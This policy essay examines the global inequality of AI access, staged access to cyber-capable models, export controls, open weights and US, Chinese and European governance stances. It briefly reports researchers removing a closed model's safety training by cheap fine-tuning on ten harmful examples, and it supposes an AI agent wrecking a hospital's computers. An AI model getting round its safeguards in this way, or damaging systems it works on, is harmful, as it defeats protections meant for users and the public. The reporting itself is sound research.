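- Someone who cares most about fair procedure would insist that an official explain the flag and hear an appeal before any payment stops.

The UNESCO and Council of Europe texts are closest to the procedural view. Neither sets an acceptable error rate, so a government could follow both and still accuse many honest people, as long as it corrected its mistakes.

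### Who has AI and who gains from it

More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, according to the Panel, but a quarter of the world's population is still offline. The means of producing AI are far more concentrated than its use. The Panel reports that in 2025 the United States accounted for 75% of the computing power of the world's "top 500" AI supercomputers, and China for 15%.

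These figures come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers about 500 systems from 2019 to 2025 that its researchers could document. Calling these the "top 500" is an overstatement, because many of the largest systems may be missing. Pilz, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Supercomputers*, estimate that their database covers only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputing performance, though they think the split between countries is broadly representative. Epoch AI's later count of chips by owner puts China's share much lower, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the United States is far ahead in both counts.

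Private companies' share of the computing power in Epoch AI's data doubled from about 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Companies produced 91% of the notable models of 2025. The Panel counts 59 of these models from the United States, 35 from China and 13 from everywhere else. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026*, which the Panel cites, lists 50 from the United States and 30 from China in its research chapter. The database behind the index keeps adding models, which may explain the difference.

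Language is another divide. People speak more than 7,000 languages, but developers train and test their models on only a small fraction. The Panel cites an estimate that over 1,000 of the neglected languages already have the speakers, data and digital tools that developers would need. A lack of money and attention is probably a bigger obstacle for these languages than technology. Recent studies suggest that the gap between major and neglected languages is not closing.

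Fair access to AI does not guarantee that its benefits are shared fairly. In a trial with nearly a thousand secondary school pupils in Türkiye, an ordinary chatbot improved results in mathematics practice by 48%, and a tutoring version that gave hints improved them by 127%. Pupils who had relied on the ordinary chatbot underperformed in a later assessment, while the tutoring version largely avoided this harm. In India, AI has helped to screen more than 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes. The screening prevented blindness because a network of clinics was already there to treat the patients it identified.

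### Dividing scarce computing power

Suppose four neighbouring countries share a pool of 1,000 chips, and each wants to adapt a medical chatbot to its languages. Each project would take four months on the whole pool. If the countries split the chips equally, all four finish after 16 months. If they take turns using the whole pool, they finish after 4, 8, 12 and 16 months. As long as the work speeds up in proportion to the number of chips, taking turns leaves three countries better off and none worse off. It is therefore a better way to run the pool than an equal split, and the countries should negotiate who goes first.

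The first country has half of the region's people, the second is the poorest, the third already has a usable chatbot in its main language, and the fourth paid for most of the chips.

| Idea of justice | Who goes first | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares (Ronald Dworkin, 1981) | The winner of a lottery, or of an auction in which all have equal bidding tokens | Should each country get the same number of tokens, or each person? |
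| Enough for all (Harry Frankfurt, 1987) | Any country without a usable chatbot | Nobody has agreed what counts as enough |
| Priority to the worst off (Derek Parfit, 1991) | The poorest country, unless others would gain far more | A larger population has to wait |
| Entitlement (Robert Nozick, 1974) | The country that paid | The money may have unjust origins |
| Fair procedure (Norman Daniels and James Sabin, 1997) | Whoever the agreed procedure selects | A fair procedure can produce a bad result |

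Dworkin imagined shipwrecked people dividing an island's resources at an auction where everyone has the same number of clamshells to spend. The division is fair if nobody prefers someone else's bundle. If each person got one token, the largest country could outbid, or nearly outbid, the other three combined. If each country got one batch, a person in a small country would have far more buying power than a person in a large one.

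Frankfurt thought equality was the wrong goal. He described ten people who each need five units of a medicine to survive, when only forty units exist. If everyone got four units, all ten would die, but giving five units each to eight people could save those eight. A shortage of computing time is less serious than a shortage of medicine because a country can wait its turn, but a clinic's patients may not be able to wait.

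Parfit objected that if equality mattered in itself, making the rich poorer would improve the world in one respect even when nobody else gained. Switching off American data centres would make computing power more equal, but it would not help anyone in Eritrea. Parfit's own view avoids this problem because it counts only benefits to people and gives more weight to those who are worse off. Daniels and Sabin wrote about health care rationing, where people will never agree on one principle, and asked that decision-makers publish their reasons, use reasons that all sides can accept as relevant, hear appeals, and have someone enforce these conditions. This approach would suit a regional pool of computing power, whose members are unlikely to agree on one principle of fairness within the useful life of the chips.

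These theories disagree more sharply about the world as a whole. Equal shares per person would cut the American share of computing power from about 75% to about 4% and raise China's slightly, to around 17%. John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) allows inequalities only when they benefit the least advantaged the most, so under its principle the question is whether the current distribution does that. American companies could answer that their spending is the reason a farmer in Kenya can use a chatbot. A critic could reply that the same spending with wider sharing would help the farmer more. Data centres in Virginia also serve users in Nairobi, so the location of the chips is a poor guide to who benefits.

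Rawls applied this rule only within a society. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he argued that rich nations must help struggling ones establish decent institutions, but that this duty ends once those institutions exist. Charles Beitz had argued in 1979 that trade binds countries together closely enough for the rule to apply worldwide. Much of the dispute about AI and inequality is about whether rich countries owe poorer ones help with skills and regulators, as Rawls's view implies, or a share of the gains, as Beitz's does.

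### Who bears the risks and costs

Job losses from AI may fall more heavily on richer countries. The World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) puts 14.2% of jobs in high-income countries at risk of automation by generative AI, compared with 4.5% in low- and middle-income countries. But workers who lose their jobs in rich countries are more likely to have unemployment insurance, and institutions may matter as much as exposure. The Panel cites a study in which employment among young Americans in the most exposed occupations fell by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish data showed almost no effect. The two studies didn't measure the same thing, so this comparison is suggestive at best.

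Poorer countries are less protected against misuse. Models are less safe in many local languages, and their safeguards may not fit local habits, so they could miss mobile-money fraud in East Africa, for example. According to the Panel, the global South also bears a disproportionate share of the harm from mining for chip materials, water use and electronic waste, though nobody yet measures this harm in a standard way. If AI moves income from workers to the owners of a few companies, governments that depend on taxing wages could lose revenue while the profits are recorded abroad.

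The theories disagree less about these costs than about access. Anyone who wants equality, sufficiency or priority for the worst off has a reason to spend money on the least protected countries. Even Nozick, who rejected taxing the rich to help the poor, thought that people who violate others' rights must compensate them. A hospital whose computers an AI agent has wrecked could appeal to any of these theories. Donors also have a selfish reason to pay when their own protection depends on the least protected country.

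### Who has a say

Guterres said in Bridgetown that AI was driving "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind", according to allAfrica. Few countries have much influence over that transfer. The Panel cites a 2025 UN trade agency report, which found that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, were not taking part in the main discussions on AI governance, and that fewer than a third of developing countries had a national AI strategy. The Global Dialogue in July 2026 included many of these countries for the first time. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, told Goldberg that 135 countries mentioned AI in their General Assembly speeches in 2026, up from nearly 50 in 2025 and three in 2017.

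Bąk, Sarin and Mak (2026), in *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture*, value the UN as the only forum where every country has an equal seat. But giving countries equal votes represents people unequally. Barbados and India each have one vote in the General Assembly, though India has about 5,000 times as many people. Others would give a say to everyone a decision affects, a principle that the political theorist Robert Goodin defended in 2007. Since AI affects nearly everyone, this principle rules out leaving the decisions to the countries that build the models. Gill argues that the most exposed countries should help shape decisions instead of adapting to them, which is close to giving priority to the worst off.

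A seat does little for a government that cannot judge what it is voting on. Bąk and colleagues say countries need regulators who can assess a model, procurement officials who can spot a biased one, and judges who understand disputes about it. They want the Dialogue to name people responsible for a short list of tasks and to report on progress, as UN members do when they review each other's human rights records. The Panel notes that most rich governments also lack the technical staff to keep up. Civil society groups want more than a seat, and the Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance's *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026) calls for an approach to AI led by the global South and based on human rights.

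### Training centres, a fund and shared chips

The UN's most advanced remedy is a network that helps countries build AI skills. It now has 27 centres of excellence in five regions, according to WAM. That is about one for every seven UN members. The count doesn't show how many people the centres have trained or whether those people stay in their countries.

Guterres has also proposed a global fund for AI capacity. In New Delhi in February 2026 he gave a target of $3 billion, which he described as less than 1% of one technology company's yearly revenue. By late November the fund was still a proposal. Even the full amount would be small beside commercial spending. The Panel projects that five American companies will invest about $770 billion in 2026, or $3 billion about every day and a half. The hardware of xAI's Colossus, the leading AI supercomputer of March 2025, cost $7 billion, more than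 twice the fund's target. The fund could still pay for a great deal of training, language data and testing.

Participants in the Bridgetown summit proposed that governments, companies and philanthropies create shared regional pools of chips to give every country a basic level of computing power, according to Xinhua. Its report includes no budget, date or definition of "basic", but the word suggests that supporters want every country to have enough computing power, not an equal share.

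Gill and Dhar, in *AI will not scale globally without new capacity infrastructure*, explain why chips alone would not be enough. In their example, an engineer in London can test a change to a model every half hour, while one in Lagos may wait days. India offers 38,000 chips at subsidised prices, but a researcher in Ghana cannot use them without agreed rules on access, scheduling, and the ownership of data and results. Gill and Dhar suggest following the example of the network that handles data from CERN, the European physics laboratory. It links 170 computing centres in 42 countries and serves more than 12,000 scientists.

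Computing power is somewhat harder to share for AI than it is at CERN. Physicists can split their work into millions of separate jobs and run them in different places, whereas training a large model requires many chips in constant communication. CERN's physicists also work on the same experiments, while the users of an AI pool may be commercial rivals or hold confidential medical records. The work of adapting an existing model is easier to share because it needs much less computing power than training a new one, so regional pools are more likely to produce a good Tigrinya translator than a rival to the leading American models.

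Richer middle powers have a more ambitious option. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) argues that they could pool their computing power and build their own frontier models within a few years, though keeping up would probably require much more investment. As evidence that the talent exists, it says 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes people who have already left for American companies and would have to be persuaded to return. This option offers little to countries that have neither chips nor researchers.

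### Does spreading AI deepen dependence?

In *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, McNeil (2026) argues that these remedies could worsen the problem they address. The Panel warns that a few companies control AI but also recommends spreading AI quickly with private investment. A country might build its own data centre through a local company and still depend on Nvidia's chips, Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud software and OpenAI's models. If the big companies contributed computing credits, models and training courses to the global fund, the fund would bring them new customers. On this view, widening access and reducing the companies' power are separate goals, and the UN talks about reducing their power while pursuing wider access.

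The World Bank replies that developing countries can benefit from AI without controlling the whole supply chain. Its chief economist, Indermit Gill, said they "do not need large models or big data centers", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *World Bank Calls on Developing Countries to Embrace AI for Better Governance* (2026). In its *World Development Report 2026* (2026), the Bank accepts that importing tools is not enough and advises countries to adapt models to their own languages and institutions, keep their systems compatible with several suppliers, and build skills and infrastructure gradually.

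Some evidence suggests that local adaptation helps. The Panel cites an AI assistant in one country's national health app that was right in 93% of first-stage medical assessments, compared with 85% for a similar foreign product. Open-weight models also reduce dependence on suppliers, since a ministry can keep using a saved copy.

The reply is convincing about health and education, where a cheap adapted model may be all a country needs, but less convincing about power. Having three suppliers gives a ministry some bargaining strength, but if all three run on chips from one company and answer to one government, they could all cut it off at once. A saved model also becomes outdated, and the ministry cannot make its developer release the next one. McNeil accepts that the UN cannot order companies to give up control, and he does not say who would supply the alternatives. A country that refused foreign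 AI until it had its own might wait decades and lose patients whom an imported tool could have helped.

The fund and the pools could lessen the conflict by buying from several suppliers, preferring models that countries can keep, and requiring that users be able to take their data elsewhere. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said in Bridgetown that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. These measures would help a small country test and use AI, but building the most capable models would stay out of its reach.

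## Must controls against misuse make access to AI unfair?

Most controls on misuse work by denying somebody access, so they conflict with efforts to spread AI. A company turns away customers it cannot check, a licensing office refuses a shipment of chips, or a developer decides not to publish a model's weights. Each decision may stop a criminal, but it also stops honest people who can't prove their honesty. Proof usually requires a well-known name, a security team and a government that the supplier's government trusts. Institutions in poor countries are the least likely to have all of these.

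Restricting access can be fair. Requiring a prescription for morphine, for example, is fair only if everyone who needs the drug can get one. In 2026, access to the strongest AI models for cyber defence required a similar kind of approval, but the organisations known to have obtained it were mostly in rich countries allied with the United States.

### Who got the strongest cyber models

Staged access means giving a capability first, or only, to users the developer has selected and checked. Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune that on 7 April 2026 Anthropic gave large technology and security companies a preview of its Claude Mythos model through Project Glasswing. The programme had about 50 partners, most of them American, including Microsoft, Apple and JPMorgan Chase. Business Standard's *India gets access to Anthropic's powerful AI cyber security model Mythos* reports that banks, regulators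 and governments elsewhere asked to join, or at least to hear about the flaws Anthropic had found.

In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), partners had to meet the company's security requirements and have software on which an attack could be catastrophic. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The newly admitted countries in a list relayed by Business Standard are India and 13 richer ones, none of them in Africa or Latin America. The list comes from unnamed sources and may be incomplete. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also joined.

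The figure of 100 million has a sensible purpose, because when the maker of a widely used program fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the update is safer, including a bank in Nairobi that had no access to the model. But only about 16 countries have more than 100 million people, so as a strict rule the figure would exclude any organisation whose software serves a single smaller country. It also leaves out how badly people would suffer and what other protection they have.

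On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a powerful model with added safeguards, to the public, according to South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026). Three days later, a US order led the company to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) traces the order to a Commerce Department letter. The ban did not distinguish between a Canadian hospital and a Russian spy. It applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

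Two weeks later the government let more than 100 "trusted" American organisations use Mythos 5, many of them among the country's largest companies, according to South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). At the government's request, OpenAI also limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners. Security professionals objected that such limits put defenders at a disadvantage, according to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*.

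In April OpenAI added a model called GPT-5.4-Cyber to its own staged access programme. The company briefed US agencies and the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), and vetted government applicants the same way as commercial ones, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026). In November 2026 OpenAI described the levels of the programme, now called Daybreak, as follows.

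| Level | Who can have it | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary customers | Code review and patching, with the usual refusals |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals for defensive work on some models, but not on GPT-6 Astra |
| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations only | Fewer refusals on Astra, specialised cyber models, and simulated attacks on systems whose owners agree |

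People without approval therefore still get something useful, although Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders faced high refusal rates from the leading models in August. When deciding whom to approve, OpenAI considers identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last factor favours a security firm over a hospital that only wants to protect itself.

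OpenAI has tried to reach poorer defenders. In September it committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support, first in the United States and then in partner countries, according to its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). Later that month it offered access to Ukraine, whose national response team handled nearly 6,000 incidents in 2025, including attacks on hospitals. NATO and the cyber agencies of the EU, France, Germany and Poland also have access.

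Access seems to help those who get it. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that Poland's response team used the company's models to help find six flaws in MikroTik router software. The manufacturer released fixes, and the Polish team confirmed that the fixes stopped attacks it had already observed. OpenAI is praising its own product, but the fixes are available to MikroTik's customers everywhere.

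Misuse can occur in a country before it is given access. Anthropic's September report on abuse of Claude included cases from Kenya, the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Sudan and Mali, according to the Institute for Security Studies' *Africa Must Prepare for AI-Powered Cyber Threats At Scale* (2026). None of the five appears in the reported lists of countries with access, though some of the 2,000 organisations OpenAI had approved by September may be based there.

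### Licences for chips

Chip licences sort buyers mainly by country, which is easy to administer but crude. The US rule of January 2025, which the government withdrew that May, put countries into tiers and capped the computing power that companies could send to many of them. Under a national cap, a university's order would have counted against the same total as an order from a front company.

Export licences are probably not the main reason that poor countries have few chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a count of only 30 countries with cloud data centres that rent out AI processors. Cost, electricity and a lack of customers would explain much of that even without export laws. The rules do more damage by being unpredictable, since a government can't plan a national computing centre around a policy that may change within months.

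Export controls also serve purposes other than security. In August 2025 the US government let Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue, but taking a share of the revenue would not make a chip safer if it were too dangerous to sell. In Business Standard's *AI export curbs blur the line between security and mercantilism*, an Indian columnist asks whether economic nationalism is also behind the newer curbs on models. The column also reports that China's commerce ministry has talked with technology companies about limiting exports of the country's best models. If both countries restricted exports, poorer countries could lose their two main sources of advanced AI.

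### Could restricting open models reduce safety?

Open weights are the usual way around these barriers, because a country that can't train a leading model can download one. In April 2026 Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argued in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting open weights to protect safety may undermine it. If governments restrict access without offering an alternative, he expects people to turn to unapproved tools, foreign cloud services or suppliers outside Western regulation. Regulators would then see less of what dangerous users do, and honest users would depend more on foreign companies.

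Gomes adds that restriction does not achieve its aim because closed models share the main weakness of open ones. Researchers broke the safety training of a closed OpenAI model by retraining it on ten harmful examples through the company's own service, for less than 20 cents.

His evidence shows that people evade restrictions. American prosecutors broke up a network that smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, and in a survey of 302 security leaders, 69% knew or suspected that staff were using forbidden chatbots. But neither figure shows that a restriction made anyone less safe, and an employee who pastes a report into a forbidden chatbot has little in common with someone seeking a weapon. The retraining experiment is also less damaging than it looks, because a company can screen retraining jobs on its own service and close the account, which nobody can do with a downloaded copy.

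Banning would-be attackers from a hosted AI service reduces attacks only if enough of them give up instead of switching to a downloaded model that nobody monitors. Suppose 1,000 would-be attackers use the service, and monitoring stops 60% of them. If the company bans them all, attacks fall only if more than 600 give up.

Gomes's argument is therefore strong against closing hosted services to whole countries, as Washington did in June. Punto Informatico's *Gli USA limitano Mythos 5 e GPT-5.6, la Cina riduce il gap* points out that Zhipu published its open-weight GLM-5.2 while that order was in force. The argument is weaker against withholding weights, because downloaded models are not monitored anyway. It still has some force if users switch from a careful developer's open model to a careless developer's.

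The argument for still restricting weights is that publishing a dangerous model is permanent, while withholding a harmless one for six months delays its use by only that long. Özcan and colleagues add that the lack of a catastrophe so far is not evidence of safety, and that waiting for clear proof of harm could be harmful. Gomes accepts that limits can reduce real risks from extreme capabilities, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest.

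For most models, the evidence favours openness. GitHub, the main site where programmers share code, hosted nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, about twice as many as a year earlier, according to figures cited by Özcan and colleagues. The number of contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America rose sharply. There is little evidence that withholding a translation or tutoring model would prevent harm.

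The evidence favours a short delay in widening access to the strongest hacking models, since Glasswing's partners had time to find serious flaws before comparable models spread. Open models have lately taken some months to become able to do the same work as restricted ones. Once they can, continued restriction mostly hinders people who obey the rules.

### Concentrated power and captured regulators

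Giving these decisions to a strong international body would create new dangers. If it could switch off chips remotely, it might use that power against inconvenient research, commercial rivals or political opponents. Even allies might refuse to buy chips that a foreign official could disable. Gomes quotes researchers who favour controls on computing power but concede that these could "entrench authoritarian regimes".

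Companies could also capture the overseer, meaning that it would come to serve the firms it was supposed to control. They could do this without bribery, because they know the most about their models and can offer the overseer's staff better-paid jobs. They can also afford rules that would ruin smaller rivals. If a compulsory audit cost $5 million, a company with $50 billion in revenue could easily pay for it, while a laboratory with a budget of $10 million would probably close.

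The June order shows how secrecy makes both worries worse. The Business Standard columnist speculated that the order might have been partly an attempt to pressure Anthropic, which had tried to limit how the Pentagon used its technology. Such speculation is hard to refute when a government gives no reasons.

Supporters of oversight reply that power is already concentrating without it. The transfer that Guterres described in Bridgetown runs from states to a few companies and individuals, according to allAfrica. In 2026 two companies and one government largely decided who could use the strongest American cyber models, and they followed no common rules. This is good evidence that doing nothing won't keep power dispersed, but it doesn't show that a new agency would disperse it. An agency that answered to the same few states would add legal authority to the economic power those states already have.

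Much depends on the agency's design. Gomes proposes that several parties would each have to sign a shutdown instruction with their own digital key, so that no single government or company could trigger one. Releasing a nuclear weapon similarly takes more than one person. A log that nobody could secretly alter would record each decision. The agency's powers would expire unless members renewed them, and civil society groups would have seats and could challenge decisions.

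Choosing how many signatures to require is a dilemma. If any two of five key-holders could act, they could shut down the other three, but if four had to agree, any two could block action against themselves.

### Four ways to reduce the conflict

Countries could be guaranteed access to AI models or chips in return for securing their accounts, reporting incidents and accepting audits. Nuclear safeguards rest on a similar bargain, and American export law has a small precedent. Since 2007, approved buyers in selected countries, at first only China, have been able to receive certain goods without a separate licence for each if they accept monitoring. Gomes proposes extending this to chips with built-in safeguards and subsidising them first for public services such as health systems.

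A guarantee from the supplier alone would be weak. Anthropic could not honour any promise to foreign customers once its government had ordered otherwise, so the supplier's government would also have to sign and agree to give notice. Mia Mottley of Barbados wants buyers to have a matching right to switch off a foreign model in an emergency, and thinks that right should be "a condition of the sale".

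**Local testing.** Gomes suggests testing bodies under the African Union, ASEAN in Southeast Asia or Mercosur in South America. Small countries could also share specialists, as they do in the regional registries that hand out internet addresses. They could then show a supplier that they meet its conditions, and check for themselves whether a model is safe in their languages. *The Mythos of Digital Sovereignty* (Jili, 2026) also links access to frontier models with the capacity of institutions.

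**Priority for defenders.** In October Anthropic (2026) began offering open-source projects free, regular security scans by its strongest models. Most software depends on open-source code, so the scans can protect organisations that would never have applied for access. But Anthropic says the hard part is now checking and fixing flaws, which needs people as well as models.

A delegate from a small state, if given a seat in standard-setting, would probably have objected to a figure of 100 million people. Gomes warns that without regional institutions, poorer countries could end up using a verification system they have no part in governing.

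### A test for restrictions

A restriction on access is easier to justify if it meets five conditions:

- **Necessary:** it prevents a harm that milder measures would not prevent.
- **Proportionate:** the harm it prevents outweighs the benefits that people lose.
- **Same criteria for all:** applicants who pose the same risk get the same answer, whatever their nationality or wealth.
- **Reasons and appeal:** people who are refused learn why, and someone other than the original decision-maker can overturn the decision.
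- **End date:** it lapses unless somebody renews it on fresh evidence.

The June order failed the third condition because it applied by nationality, and it could hardly meet the fourth without giving detailed reasons. Project Glasswing does better on the first two conditions, but only Anthropic judges whether it meets them.

### A hospital network asks for access

Suppose a public network of 30 hospitals treats 8 million people in a low-income country. A local contractor wrote its patient records system, so no foreign software company will find and fix its flaws. The network has four security staff. It asks an AI developer for access to the developer's strongest restricted model so that it can search its own systems for weaknesses.

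Refusal is necessary only if the danger is real and milder measures would fail. Someone might steal the account, or an official might use it to spy on the government's critics. Refusing access to a year-old model would achieve little, because criminals can probably download something comparable. The danger is greater with the newest model, but the developer could limit the account to named staff and the network's own systems, require physical security keys and record every request. OpenAI's programme already includes several of these measures.

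Suppose, for illustration, that access would cut the yearly chance of a crippling attack on the hospitals from 20% to 15%, and that there is a 2% chance that someone steals the account. Access prevents more harm than it causes unless a stolen account would do, on average, more than two and a half times as much damage as an attack on the hospitals. Close monitoring would make damage on that scale less likely, since the developer could shut the account within hours. A security service with legal control over the hospitals is a bigger worry, because it could misuse the account for longer while appearing to do routine work.

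The developer should apply the same criteria to the hospitals as it would to a similar network in Ohio. OpenAI names health systems among the defenders it wants to help, and the offer to Ukraine shows that it can extend access to civilian services abroad. In either place, it is fair to refuse hospitals that can't protect an account. The developer could then help them meet the standard or let a more secure organisation do the work. OpenAI lets approved users test other organisations' systems with the owners' permission, so a national cyber team could test the hospitals' software. In a country where the state spies on its critics, a regional body would be a safer choice.

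OpenAI's public guide lists the factors behind its decisions but describes no appeal against a refusal. An independent reviewer with a 30-day deadline would be enough for a case like this. Any refusal should also lapse after six months unless the developer can show that no comparable open model has appeared.

On these terms the developer should not simply refuse. It could immediately give the network a slightly older model that refuses fewer requests, and let a trusted outside team run the newest one. The network would then need help with the results. If the search found 300 real flaws and the four staff could fix ten a month, the repairs would take two and a half years, so money for engineers might protect the patients more than a better model would.

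## Why do governments find it hard to agree?

Guaranteed access to AI models, shared testing and a right of appeal would all require promises between governments, and the most powerful governments want different ones. AI100, a research project at Stanford University, published its first general report in five years on 10 November 2026. Its researchers concluded that talks since 2023 had produced scattered summits and declarations without legal force, according to Kommersant's *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса* (2026). They criticise the United States and China for treating AI as a contest they must win, but see no way to set rules without those two countries.

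### The American case: innovation and the lead

Donald Trump's administration argues that global rules would hold back innovation and cost the United States its lead. In February 2025, the United States refused to sign a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI in Paris. Vice-President JD Vance warned there that restricting AI now would unfairly benefit established companies and paralyse one of the most promising technologies in generations, according to ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*. Compulsory audits would indeed be hardest on small laboratories. But the administration's alternative lets established companies write the standards. It is a voluntary accord in which six large companies promised to set minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to TNOnline's *EUA* (2026).

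Trump described the importance of leading in AI on 20 November 2026 by saying "Whoever wins SI wins," according to a CBS News report cited in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said the same day that American laboratories' lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The lead does help defenders who can use the newest American models, but only for the months before open-weight models catch up.

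The administration also distrusts international bodies. In a speech against "globalist" regulation on 19 November, Trump called AI "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. His supporters use "globalist" for institutions they accuse of putting foreign interests above American ones. The United States has most of the leading AI developers but only one of 193 votes in the UN General Assembly.

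Trump is more willing to make rules with a single rival. The day after that speech, he announced that he and Xi Jinping would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He did not say what the guardrails would contain or when negotiations would begin. He seems to object less to limits themselves than to limits that other countries write. Some American politicians want much stricter limits. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, according to VOA.

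### The Chinese case: equal states and a new organisation

The Chinese government supports a system in which every state has an equal voice and the UN has the central role. In July 2026 Xi called for "just and equitable" global governance and warned against "overstretching the national security concept". The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* interprets this warning as a rebuke of American policy. In this view, one country is using safety as an excuse for chip controls that are meant to keep others behind.

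China has also created its own body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which it had proposed a year earlier. Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July. WAICO's declared aim is to make AI beneficial, safe and fair, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative Xi launched in 2023. In November China's ambassador in Washington invited the United States to join, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*.

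In *Интеллектуальное большинство*, Anna Sytnik, a Russian specialist who advises on the BRICS group of large emerging economies, examines WAICO's founding agreement. WAICO is open to all states and covers only civilian AI. Each member has one vote on its council, which decides by a two-thirds majority if it cannot reach consensus. The UN gives 193 states a place to discuss principles but does not provide chips, cloud computing or rights to models, and Sytnik sees this as a practical reason to have another body alongside it. WAICO is meant to train specialists, run joint projects and match countries that need technology with those that can supply it.

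The same agreement gives critics reasons to doubt China's motives. WAICO's headquarters are in Shanghai, and the Chinese government keeps the treaty documents. Members may take disputes to consultation but not to compulsory arbitration. The agreement creates no permanent independent scientific body, though WAICO intends to help align technical standards. It also doesn't limit how much of the budget one donor may provide or require a public register of donations. A rich member could therefore gain influence over the staff and projects without winning a vote. Sytnik asks whether the organisation will give poorer countries technological power to match their numbers or merely extend Chinese influence.

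WAICO had grown to 38 founders by 12 August, none of them from the G7 or the EU. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), relaying a report from the Chinese magazine Caixin, describes it as an effort to shape governance outside the UN system. That is in tension with China's support for the UN, although the agreement commits members to the purposes of the UN Charter. China also has a commercial interest in a forum that promotes access to AI, since its companies offer open-weight models to countries that cannot easily buy American technology. The offer can still be useful to a country that needs the models, but that interest is a reason to ask for the missing rules on donors and disputes.

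### Europe and the middle powers

The 2025 Paris declaration had 61 signatories, including China, India, Japan and Canada. The United States and Britain refused to sign it, for nearly opposite reasons. US Vice President JD Vance feared too much regulation, while the British government complained that the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not deal with national security.

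European governments argue that a company selling AI to their citizens should obey their laws wherever it is based, as the AI Act requires. But European leaders also want to catch up. At the same Paris summit, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced a €200 billion plan for AI, including four large computing centres where European companies could train the most advanced models. An American official who sees the EU fine OpenAI while subsidising its competitors will suspect protectionism, even if each policy makes sense by itself.

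Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, hopes Britain can lead a G20 agreement that would unite rich countries around common AI standards, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico report. His model is Gordon Brown, who used Britain's previous G20 presidency to strengthen financial regulation after the 2008 crash. One person who knows the discussions told Politico that success would be a huge victory for middle powers. Another described the approach as almost a "coalition of the willing", the name of the group of countries that promised to support Ukraine after a ceasefire. That group has spent nearly two years on security arrangements that are not yet in place. Burnham's pact would need the approval of the United States and China, and British officials expect to begin with private talks.

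Brown also had an advantage that Burnham lacks. In 2009 every large economy was already suffering from the crash, so none could hope to gain by waiting.

Many middle powers avoid choosing a side. India signed the Paris declaration in 2025 and joined an American-led declaration on supply chains in 2026. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, the American initiative behind that declaration, in June 2026 and became a founder of WAICO in July. Sytnik reports that Washington has drafted a warning that countries joining the rival Chinese system could lose their place in the American one. If the administration issues and enforces it, countries that might have carried proposals between the two camps will have to leave one of them.

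### Developing countries: access first

Many developing countries prioritize access to AI over limits on it. They argue that they did not create the most dangerous systems, cannot afford to build them, and would be agreeing to restrictions that lock in the present gap. At WAICO's first summit, an Iranian foreign ministry official, Mohammad Reza Ghaebi, demanded fair, non-discriminatory and affordable access to models and computing power for all countries, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. He added that technological restrictions and "unilateral coercive measures" widen the gap. Iran is an unusual advocate because it is under heavy sanctions, which its demand would also relieve. But governments without that motive, such as that of Barbados, have made similar requests.

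American policy is moving the other way. Trump said on 20 November that he would not let American companies build data centres abroad. The November rule on chips extended licence requirements to more countries, including Indonesia and Brazil, both founders of WAICO. China has promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years. If only the other 37 founders used them, each would get about 27 places a year. A government may still prefer that modest offer to a new licence requirement.

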